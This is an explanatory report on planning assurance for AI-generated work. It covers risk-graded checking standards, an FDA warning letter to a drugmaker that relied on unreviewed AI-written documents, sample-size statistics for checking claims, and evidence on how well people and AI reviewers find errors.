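Some AI output can't meet the tests however carefully the parties write the criteria. An advertising slogan is good if people like it, and two competent judges may disagree completely, so the criterion "the slogan is memorable" fails the test of reliability. The parties could replace it with something measurable, such as at least 120 of 200 people remembering the slogan a day later. A provider could then give assurance, but only on the survey result, which is relevant if the client wants a memorable slogan rather than a tasteful one.

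Forecasts fail for a different reason. The criterion for the report's demand forecast is clear, but nobody can apply it yet. For financial forecasts, accountants use the IAASB's ISAE 3400. The provider normally concludes in negative form on whether the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast, and in positive form on whether the preparers calculated it properly from those assumptions. The provider gives no opinion on whether the forecast will come true.

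If a system has a long record of forecasts, the provider can check that record instead. Suppose it gave 500 past events an 80 per cent probability. If about 400 of them happened, that would suggest its probabilities are well calibrated, at least for events of that kind. The subject matter is then the system rather than a single forecast, so LBMC's preference for looking at the system is right in this case.

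### How strict the check should be

The level of checking should depend on how much harm a material error could do, whether anyone could undo it, how much users rely on the work and how much the checking costs.

How much harm an error does is separate from how easily it can be reversed, though the two are easy to confuse. A wrong price in a published report may do little harm to each reader, but a correction will never reach everyone who copied the price into a spreadsheet. The time it takes to notice an error also matters. An error found within a week, before a fund has transferred any money, is far less serious than the same error found five years later.

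Reliance depends on what other evidence the user has. If the fund has commissioned two other reports on the same market, an error in any one report is less likely to decide the investment. In the board-minutes example, the auditor also had to read the minutes, and the FRC notes that the firm would otherwise have tolerated fewer faults in the tool.

A simple calculation can compare the cost of a stricter check with the loss it would avoid. Suppose limited assurance would leave a 15 per cent chance that the fund acts on a materially wrong report, and reasonable assurance a 5 per cent chance. If acting on a wrong report would cost the fund €4 million on average, the stricter check avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × €4 million = €400,000, so it is worth buying even if it costs €30,000 more. For a memo whose worst likely error would waste €2,000 of staff time, the same reduction in risk is worth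 €200.

This reasoning works when the person paying for the check also bears the loss. A drug manufacturer pays for checking its documents, but patients suffer most if the documents are wrong. If the manufacturer counts only its own expected losses, it will check too little. This is a good reason for the law, or a standard with legal backing, to set a minimum level of checking.

### Schemes that tie rigour to consequences

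DO-178C, an aviation software standard published in 2011 by the US standards organization RTCA, has five software levels based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

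Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives, but someone independent of the developer must confirm 30 of them at level A, compared with 18 at level B. The testing requirements also get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program releases the brakes when the wheels are turning and the pilot has moved a lever, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the brakes release.

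IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, defines its safety integrity levels by how often equipment fails. Equipment that acts only occasionally, such as the emergency valve on the gas pipeline, is at level 1 if it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If pressure in the pipeline would exceed the limit once every 10 years, and the operator will accept an explosion at most once in 20,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in 2,000 times, which is level 3.

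This gives the person installing the valve the information that the accountants' label "reasonable" leaves out. But the number applies to the whole safety function, including sensors and motors, whose failure rates engineers can measure. The rate of failures caused by software design mistakes is hard to measure, so for programs the commission recommends particular methods of development and checking, with stricter ones at higher levels. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software either.

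In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a scheme specifically for AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The drug company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

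The risk assessment combines two ratings. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence counts relative to other evidence. The FDA illustrates the ratings with two hypothetical cases.

The FDA rates the risk of an AI model by the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, and it gives two examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to choose low-risk participants who can go home. Influence is high because no other evidence enters the decision, and consequence is high because someone sent home could have the reaction, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system uses images to check whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right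 volume. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the influence low and the risk medium.

The rating of the vials seems a little generous. Measuring a sample would probably reveal a fault that affects the whole batch. But if one vial in a batch of 10,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 50, the sample has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. For isolated faults, the decision still depends almost entirely on the AI system. A second check should reduce the influence rating only for the kinds of error it can catch.

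The FDA's scheme suits AI output better than a scale based on harm alone, because it also considers how much a decision relies on the model. A company can lower the risk by adding independent evidence as well as by improving the model. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and fuller descriptions for high-risk models, and may ask for very little information about some low-risk ones. The scheme doesn't cover AI used to draft a regulatory submission, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

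The scheme isn't in force. The FDA's page still marks the document as a draft, "Not for implementation", and even a final version would be non-binding. The agency drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions containing AI components when writing the draft, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. It has since agreed ten broader principles with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), published in January 2026. The FDA's drug centre has also added to its list of planned guidance, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

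The timing is uncertain because several senior supporters of AI have left the agency, including its commissioner and its chief AI officer, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA listed as a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau that it was now unclear who was leading AI work across the agency.

### Three cases compared

The table applies the planning decisions to three pieces of AI-written work. The levels are suggestions, since no standard prescribes them for AI output in general.

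| | Internal memo | Published report | Drug specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A summary of energy news for the consultancy's analysts | The market report with 2,000 claims | The limits for strength and purity that a drug must meet |
| Harm from a material error | Wasted hours | A bad investment | Injury or death |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with another memo | Partly, if the error comes to light before the deal | Not for patients who have taken the drug |
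| Reliance | Low, as analysts look up anything important | High for the fund, mixed for other readers | High, as staff test the drug against it |
| Subject matter | The memo | The report, with evidence about the system | Each document |
| Main criteria | Key figures match their sources | All five criteria in the earlier table | Scientific accuracy and every applicable legal requirement |
| Level | No assurance; the author checks the key figures | Reasonable for claims that support the investment, limited for the rest | At least reasonable, in addition to the manufacturer's own mandatory review |

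These answers hold only while the use stays the same. If an analyst pastes a paragraph of the memo into a client's report, people outside the firm will rely on it, and the reasons for leaving it unchecked no longer apply.

### The Purolea warning letter

The drug specification has a real counterpart at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its factory in October 2025. The company told them it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which govern how staff make each product.

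In its warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA objected that the company hadn't reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules. The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without first completing the legally required validation of its manufacturing process. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

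DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter to Purolea as the first time the FDA has cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations. The agency did not object to the use of AI as such, as a lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) also noted. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI again, the letter requires an authorized person from its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving its drugs, to review and clear any AI output used for compliance.

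By the criteria in the table, the company checked its specifications about as much as an internal memo needs. The letter is weaker evidence about the quality of AI-written documents, because the FDA doesn't identify a wrong figure in any of them and many of its findings have little to do with AI. Investigators saw insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. A company this careless might have done no better with documents written by a person.

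The missing validation is more instructive because a reviewer could have confirmed every sentence the AI agent wrote and still not have learned that the law required another step. Clearance by a person helps only if they know the rules or work from an independent list of them. The FDA also told Purolea that it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. Such an audit is more likely to reveal a missing step than a review of the documents alone. Purolea had already stopped production, but some of its drugs were still on sale and within their expiry dates, and the FDA asked how the company would verify them.

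European regulators indicated in draft guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, known as Annex 22, that manufacturers should not use generative AI in critical applications. A 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing it in some form, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, and the agency called in experts in mid-2026 while it considered the responses. A ban would be easier to enforce than a graded check, but it would stop a competent manufacturer from using an AI draft that its quality unit had checked line by line.

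## How many outputs to check

Suppose the provider has agreed criteria for the energy report and must now decide how many of its 2,000 claims to check against their sources. The pension fund has set the tolerable error rate at 1 per cent, or 20 wrong claims, provided no single error would change its decision. Under the planning formula, the provider can accept a detection risk of 5 per cent if it doesn't rely on the consultancy's controls, and 10 per cent if it relies on them to stop half of all material errors.

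### When every checked claim is right

If a share p of the claims is wrong, a claim picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such claims are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider wants this probability to be no higher than its detection risk when p is at the tolerable rate. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = ln(risk) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable error rate)

At a 1 per cent tolerable rate and a 5 per cent risk, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the provider must check 299 claims and find no errors. At five minutes each, this takes about 25 hours instead of 167. If the provider relies on the consultancy's controls and accepts a 10 per cent risk, it needs to check only 230 claims, which saves nearly six hours. For a 5 per cent risk, dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives almost the same answer without logarithms.

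The formula assumes an unlimited number of claims. When there are only 2,000, each correct claim the provider checks slightly raises the share of wrong ones among those left, and an exact calculation gives 277 claims instead of 299, or 217 instead of 230. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes for audits of federal agencies, describes this reduction as generally small unless the sample exceeds 10 per cent of the population. The examples below mostly use the simpler figure of 299.

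Auditors would call this result 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. They mean that a report with 1 per cent or more of its claims wrong would pass such a check at most 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular report is good enough.

The calculation also depends on drawing the claims from a complete list. GAO tells auditors to test whether the population is complete before they sample from it. This matters more than usual for an AI-written report because someone, or more likely a program, must first split the text into claims. If the program skips claims in footnotes and chart labels, those claims cannot be selected, and an error-free sample is no evidence about them.

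A check that allows no errors can also reject good reports. A report with only two wrong claims in 2,000 has a tenth of the errors the fund allows, but a sample of 299 claims has a 28 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the UK auditing standard on sampling, treats this kind of mistaken rejection as a problem of efficiency because it usually leads to extra work.

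### What a smaller check supports

A provider that checks 59 claims and finds no errors has 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same result gives only about 45 per cent confidence that the rate is below the fund's limit of 1 per cent, so a report with exactly 20 wrong claims would pass more often than not.

No standard defines a check of 59 claims as limited assurance or a check of 299 as reasonable assurance. The FRC requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level, but it prescribes no number and lets the auditor determine the size by formula or by judgement.

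Auditors also use small samples in reasonable assurance engagements. When an agency's controls over compliance with a law are ineffective, GAO suggests testing at least 58 transactions, for 95 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent tolerable rate. When the controls are effective, it suggests 32, for 80 per cent confidence. For tests of the controls, it generally uses 90 per cent confidence, because auditors also learn about the controls from other tests. The sample is only one part of the evidence, so its size alone can't determine the level of assurance.

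### When an error turns up

Suppose one of the 299 claims is wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is now 1 in 299, or about seven wrong claims in the whole report, which the fund would accept. But at 95 per cent confidence, the provider can now rule out only error rates above 1.6 per cent, and that limit is higher than the fund will accept.

To allow for an error, the provider has to plan a larger sample from the start. The table gives the sizes from the same probability calculation, ignoring the small reduction in sample size for a population of 2,000.

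| Wrong claims allowed in the sample | 1% tolerable rate, 5% risk | 1% tolerable rate, 10% risk | 5% tolerable rate, 5% risk | 5% tolerable rate, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 230 | 59 | 45 |
| 1 | 473 | 388 | 93 | 77 |
| 2 | 628 | 531 | 124 | 105 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the provider needs to check about 390 claims in total if it wants to tolerate one error. The risk is higher if it checks 230 first, stops if they are all right, and checks another 158 if exactly one is wrong, because a bad report then has two chances to pass. A report with exactly 1 per cent of its claims wrong has a 9.9 per cent chance of passing at the first stage and a further 4.7 per cent chance of passing at the second, so the true risk is nearly 15 per cent.

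GAO forbids auditors to extend a sample by going back to its tables in this way, and generally wants them to consult a sampling specialist before extending one. The provider can instead set the rule for extending the sample before checking the first claim. It could, for example, check 299 claims and accept the report if all are right. If exactly one is wrong, it checks 109 more and accepts the report only if all of those are right. A report whose error rate is at the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by each route, so the total risk of accepting it stays just under 10 per cent. The maximum number of claims to check rises from 388 to 408.

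Some methods let the provider stop or continue checking at any time. *RiLACS* (2021) applies one of these to election audits, where officials can keep drawing ballots without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to financial accounts.

The method can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and bets that each claim is right, at odds that would be fair if 1 per cent of claims were wrong. If the true error rate is 1 per cent or higher, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching €20. The provider can therefore check the gambler's total after every claim and accept the report once it reaches €20.

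A gambler who stakes everything on each claim reaches the target after 299 correct claims, as in the original formula, but loses everything if a single claim is wrong. One who stakes half each time can keep betting after a wrong claim, but needs 595 correct claims to reach the target even if none are wrong. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the bets as results come in.

Whatever the plan, a provider that corrects a wrong claim must still count it as an error in the sample, because it represents similar errors among the unchecked claims. The FRC accepts the consultancy's argument that an error was a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with a high degree of certainty. If several errors share a feature, such as coming from the same database, the standard suggests testing every item with that feature. If the provider can't find a claim's source or test the claim another way, it must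 count the claim as wrong.

### Checkers who miss errors

The figure of 299 holds only if the checker recognizes every wrong claim in the sample. Auditors class the risk of missing one as non-sampling risk, because it would remain even if they examined everything.

If the checker finds only 80 per cent of errors, a report with 1 per cent of its claims wrong appears to have 0.8 per cent wrong. The sample size needed for 95 per cent confidence then rises from 299 to ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.008) = 373. A provider that stops at 299 has about 91 per cent confidence.

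This correction works only if the checker has roughly the same chance of catching every error. If it always misses misleading quotations, checking 74 more claims won't reveal any. The 80 per cent figure also has to come from testing the checker on known errors.

### Errors that come in groups

AI systems may repeat a mistake. If one misreads a table of tariffs, all ten claims it takes from that table may be wrong. Repeated errors don't affect the calculation if the provider draws each claim separately from the full list, because the chance of missing every error depends on how many errors there are, not where they are.

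But drawing claims separately is slow. A provider that has opened a long regulatory decision would rather check all ten claims that cite it than open another document. Auditors face the same choice with distant offices, and GAO notes that sampling in stages can save time and travel. However, ten claims from one document provide less information than ten from different documents.

The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between errors in the same group. A correlation of 0 means that one error doesn't make another in the group more likely, and 1 means that each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 299 claims then provide about as much information as 107 claims drawn separately, and confidence that the error rate is below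 1 per cent falls from 95 to about 66 per cent. Restoring 95 per cent confidence would take about 838 claims.

That is close to the worst case for this correlation. The loss depends on whether the affected groups contain two or three errors each or a few contain many more. Under one common model, the beta-binomial, confidence would be about 80 per cent. The provider rarely knows the pattern in advance, so it is safer to plan for the lower figure or to draw claims one at a time, which takes more work.

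The same penalty applies when a provider draws a conclusion about the AI system from many claims in a few reports. Checking 1,000 claims in one report about Spain gives weak evidence about next month's report on Poland.

### Putting more effort into the claims that matter

In a simple random sample, a claim about the tariff that makes the investment profitable is as likely to be checked as one about the year a power station opened. With 299 claims, each has a 15 per cent chance of selection.

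Stratified sampling divides the claims into groups, called strata, and treats each separately. Suppose 100 of the claims directly support the investment case. The provider could check all 100 and draw a random sample from the other 1,900. If the consultancy corrects any errors found in the 100, the fund can tolerate up to 20 errors in the rest. Ruling out that many at a 5 per cent risk requires a sample of 263 claims with no errors. This brings the total to 363 checks, compared with 277 without strata. The extra 86 checks take about seven hours and allow every important claim to be checked.

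GAO allows this combination of full testing and sampling, but warns against projecting the results of a targeted selection onto items outside it. If the 100 important claims are all correct, that is no evidence about the other 1,900, because the consultancy's editor may have taken special care with the important ones.

Drawing a separate conclusion about each of several strata quickly increases the number of outputs to check. If the fund wanted 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the 400 claims about regulation were wrong, the provider would have to check 211 of them. A smaller population reduces the required sample by more, but the provider has to check a larger share of the population.

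Financial auditors often weight the selection by value instead. In monetary unit sampling, each euro in a balance has the same chance of selection, so an invoice for €10,000 is ten times as likely to be picked as one for €1,000. Most claims in the energy report have no monetary value, but the provider could assign weights, say 10 for the 100 important claims and 1 for the rest. In 299 weighted draws, an important claim has a 64 per cent chance of selection and a routine one about 10 per cent. A clean result then gives 95 per cent confidence that the wrong claims carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, not that they make up less than 1 per cent of all claims. The method depends on accurate weights. If the provider mistakes a crucial claim for a routine one, the claim is less likely to be checked than in a simple random sample.

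Shekhar and colleagues found in simulations that sampling transactions by value usually took fewer checks than giving each the same chance of selection, with the largest gain when a few transactions carried most of the money. Multiplying each value by an AI system's prediction of how wrong the entry was reduced the number of checks further when the predictions were within 10 per cent of the truth. For predictions of unknown quality, they still sampled by value and used the predictions only to adjust the estimate, with a method that stops relying on them if they prove uninformative. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the research.

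### Why a random sample can miss a disaster

Samples sized this way offer little protection against a single error that would ruin the investment. If exactly one of the 2,000 claims contains such an error, a random sample of 299 has an 85 per cent chance of missing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the provider would have to check 1,900 claims, and checking the last 100 would add little work.

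The program that closes the gas pipeline's valve would need an impractical number of tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers would have to run about three million realistic tests without a failure, and one change to the program could make those results out of date.

Random sampling is good at estimating how common errors are, but it can miss a rare, disastrous one. The provider has to look for such errors directly, as it does when it checks all 100 important claims. Somebody can still mistake a dangerous claim for a harmless one, which is a reason to run a tool over the remaining claims too.

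### Combining a few human checks with many by AI

A provider can have an AI model check all 2,000 claims and a person check a random 200 of them. The model's results alone are biased unless it makes no mistakes or its mistakes happen to cancel out. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the share of answers an imperfect model judges correct. Rewritten for errors, it is:

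share flagged = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

If 1 per cent of a report's claims are wrong, a model that catches 80 per cent of wrong claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct ones will flag 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8 per cent of all claims, nearly three times the true error rate. Checking more claims with the same model reduces the random error in this estimate but doesn't correct its bias.

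Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human checks to measure this bias and subtract it. Suppose the model flags 4 per cent of all 2,000 claims as wrong. Among the 200 that a person also checked, the model flagged 5 per cent and the person found 3 per cent wrong. The model overstated the rate by 2 points in that sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole report is 4 − 2 = 2 per cent. The person's results alone would have given 3 per cent. A newer version gives the model's results less weight when they predict the person's results poorly.

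The person must check a random selection, since the correction assumes that the model errs as often on the unchecked claims as on the checked ones. Nobody may adjust the model's instructions after seeing how it did on those 200 claims, because the model would then look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.

The benefit depends on the squared correlation between the model's answers and the person's, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula for the number of human checks that the combination is worth:

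effective checks = human checks ÷ (1 − squared correlation × (1 − human checks ÷ all claims))

With 200 human checks and a squared correlation of 0.4, the effective number of checks is 200 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 313. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 items, the gain was about 1.5 times at a squared correlation of 0.4 and 2.3 times at 0.6. Below 0.2, the model isn't worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human checks for each thing being compared, and his software doesn't calculate a correction with fewer than 15.

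The correction is needed even when the model and people agree closely. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference, where a sound test should produce a false finding only 5 per cent of the time. With uncorrected scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common when the model and the people agreed almost perfectly by the usual measures. This is probably because, as random disagreement shrinks, a small constant bias starts to look like a real effect.

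These gains are smaller when errors are rare, as they should be in a report that is about to pass. The model in the example flags about 16 of the 20 wrong claims and 40 correct ones. Because most of its flags are false alarms, its squared correlation with a perfect human checker is only about 0.22, and combining its output with 200 human checks gives about the same precision as 250 human checks alone. If 10 per cent of the claims were wrong, the squared correlation would be 0.62 and the same 200 checks would be as precise as about 450. Prediction-powered inference is therefore more useful for measuring the error rate of a poor report than for confirming that a good report has few errors.

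*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method with the same difficulty. It tests whether a failure rate is below a limit by estimating the model's catch rate and false alarm rate from human checks, then setting a maximum share of claims the model may flag. The method subtracts a safety margin from this maximum because the estimates are uncertain. For the energy report, the maximum before the margin is the 2.8 per cent calculated above. With 200 human checks, two of which find errors, the margin is about 1.8 points, which lowers the maximum to about 1 per cent. But the model flags 2 per cent of claims even if all are correct, so a perfect report would fail. Checking 299 claims by hand would answer the question without the model.

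The method was designed for looser limits. Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a limit of 25 per cent, with 100 human checks and 10,000 model checks, and they warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare. At higher failure rates, the method could beat human checks alone if the model was accurate enough, but prediction-powered methods usually did even better.

Reusing an old measurement of a checking model's accuracy reduces the number of outputs people must check, but it can be worse than making no correction. Fiedler scored models used as judges by adding the share of right answers they accept to the share of wrong answers they reject and subtracting 1, so that guessing scores 0. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one AI model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying one model's correction to both can lead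 to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better. A provider should therefore measure its checking tool's accuracy again whenever the consultancy changes the system that writes the reports.

For a report with few errors, the model is more useful for finding wrong claims than for counting them. A person can check all 56 flagged claims, and the consultancy can correct the 16 that are wrong. The provider then draws a random sample from the 1,944 unflagged claims. The sample must still have 270 claims, all of them right, because the calculation assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. But only four wrong claims remain, so the sample has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them, compared with 5 per cent for a report at the limit.

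### Removing doubtful claims until the rest are reliable

Conformal methods change the report instead of measuring it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarizes the version that Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024. A program splits a text into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier texts whose claims people have checked.

Suppose the provider has 99 such reports. For each, it finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. It sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th for the new report. If the new report is the same kind of work as the others, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that everything left in it is true. For a 95 per cent chance, the provider uses the 95th. In general it takes the threshold in position (n + 1) × (1 − risk), rounded up, where n is the number of earlier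 reports.

The guarantee holds no matter how the AI system works or how poor the confidence scores are. Poor scores only make the filter delete more true claims to remove the false ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests the approach on systems that look up documents before answering, and stresses that the approach's effectiveness depends critically on the scores.

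For the energy report, checking 99 earlier reports of 2,000 claims each would take more than 16,000 hours. Researchers usually work with much shorter texts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, sets targets of 90 and 95 per cent for answers to 60 questions. One high-confidence false claim among 2,000 is enough to raise a report's threshold, so a filter that requires every remaining claim to be true would probably delete much of the text.

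*IntroConformal* (2026), designed for AI systems that describe images, has the more practical target of limiting the expected share of false claims among those kept. The limit could be set at 1 per cent to match the fund's tolerable rate. But it applies to an average over many reports, so, like the error rate of a batch, it may not hold for the report the fund bought.

Averages can also hide differences between subjects. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the original guarantee may not hold equally for every topic or type of question, and describes later work that extends it to particular groups. A threshold set mainly using electricity reports may be too low for a hydrogen report. The guarantee no longer holds if a new version of the AI system writes a different kind of report.

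Deleting claims can damage an argument too. If the filter removes the claim that a price cap expires in 2028 but keeps the conclusion that prices will rise in 2029, the reader no longer knows why prices will rise. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version of the filter that keeps a claim only together with the claims it depends on, but this requires a correct record of which claims depend on which, and that may not exist.

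The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions. *IntroConformal* counts the error rate as zero when no claims are left, so a filter that deleted the whole report would satisfy the guarantee. A provider could use conformal filtering to prepare a safer draft, but would still have to check the filtered report against the completeness criterion, which filtering makes harder to meet.

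## How well people and other models find errors

Checking 299 claims proves little if the checker can't recognize a wrong one, and checkers vary widely in how well they find errors. In two experiments from 2026, researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems review them. The systems found between 2 and 81 per cent of the errors. People vary too, and they tend to believe work done by a machine.

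### People reviewing AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily and to discount evidence against it. According to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit AI-written scientific text, it leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make errors of commission when they accept something false that the AI supplied, such as a tariff decision that never happened, and errors of omission when they fail to notice a problem that the AI missed, such as a pending price cap left out of an energy report.

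People sometimes leave AI errors uncorrected because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A review form can easily create the same problem. If approving a claim takes one click, but rejecting it means writing an explanation and finding the right figure, a tired reviewer will approve. The provider can make the effort more equal by requiring reviewers to paste in the supporting passage for every claim they approve.

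*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the system's advice was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. These rates are fairly low, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer, but the experiment can't confirm this because it doesn't show how they would have answered if they had seen the advice first. It also measured only errors of commission.

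Professionals may also do better than the typical experimental subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a strong incentive to hurry. Three used experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on suitable tasks. This is encouraging for assurance providers, although a junior analyst checking their 250th tariff claim may be more like the online workers than the experts.

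Reviewers can also be too harsh on work labelled as AI-generated. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites an experiment with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. It is probably still better for a provider to tell its reviewers where the work came from. Hiding this would avoid the bias, but reviewers wouldn't know to look for fabricated sources.

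These experiments measure how people respond to one suggestion at a time. The provider's staff would be checking hundreds of claims in a row, so none of the experiments shows how many errors the staff would miss in the energy report.

The FRC advises audit firms mostly on who should review AI output and what reviewers should compare it with. Reviewers need to be competent enough to spot likely faults, which for some tools requires specialist expertise beyond accounting. They should know which faults the tool tends to produce, and firms should warn them if its output sounds confident even when it is wrong. An independent view helps to reveal omissions and is useful for the rest of the review too. The FRC doesn't say when reviewers should form this view, but it is sensible to do so before reading the output. An analyst who has just read that demand will grow by 2 per cent a year will probably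 arrive at an estimate close to 2 per cent.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Models are easier to test than people because a researcher can give a dozen of them the same flawed document. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, found 71 for about $0.30 per paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Another commercial tool, Refine.ink, found 57 and cost about $50 per paper, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did.

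Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions. One paper, for example, had lost its statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and about reporting every measure the researchers took. A careful reviewer would have asked whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but no system did. Litvak notes from earlier research that models struggle to identify deleted text even when they have both versions of a document. A provider should therefore not expect an AI reviewer to help much in checking whether an output meets the completeness criterion.

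Finding 71 per cent of errors for 30 cents is impressive, but the score doesn't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the 10 papers to find those 71 errors. The other 440 or so comments may point out real faults in the original papers, or they may be false alarms or trivia. Litvak didn't measure which. Litvak also used an AI model to match the comments to the planted errors, and checked only some of the matches by hand.

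*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured how often an AI checker raised false alarms. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers who examined every flag confirmed 263 (83 per cent). The remaining 17 per cent is a tolerable rate of false alarms if a person will check the flags anyway. The tool found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes, doing best on mathematics (67 per cent) and worst on cross-references (54 per cent).

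The checker was worse at judging which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, people rated 86 as more substantive and the checker rated 76, but they agreed on only 62. A provider that followed up only the checker's 76 would have missed 24 that people rated as more substantive. A person who knows the pension fund's plans should decide which mistakes matter.

How developers build an AI reviewer greatly affects how many errors it finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. The two best systems were Skepthical, a reviewing tool, which found 71 per cent of the astrophysics errors and 77 per cent of the machine learning errors, and GPT-5.5 with structured instructions, which found 61 and 81 per cent. A model can apparently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find errors. Two open models tuned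 specially for reviewing machine learning papers found less than 3 per cent of the errors in that field, and less than 5 per cent of even the blatant ones.

A model's instructions can also make a large difference to how many errors it finds. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge whether research proposals were sound. Under a standard prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted all the sound proposals but caught only 5 per cent of the weak ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a proposal was sound. Under a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56 per cent of the weak ones but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is an old model and newer ones may accept fewer weak proposals, but any checker faces the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. If false alarms are quick to clear, as they are when the reviewer can open a cited source, the provider should choose the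 aggressive prompt.

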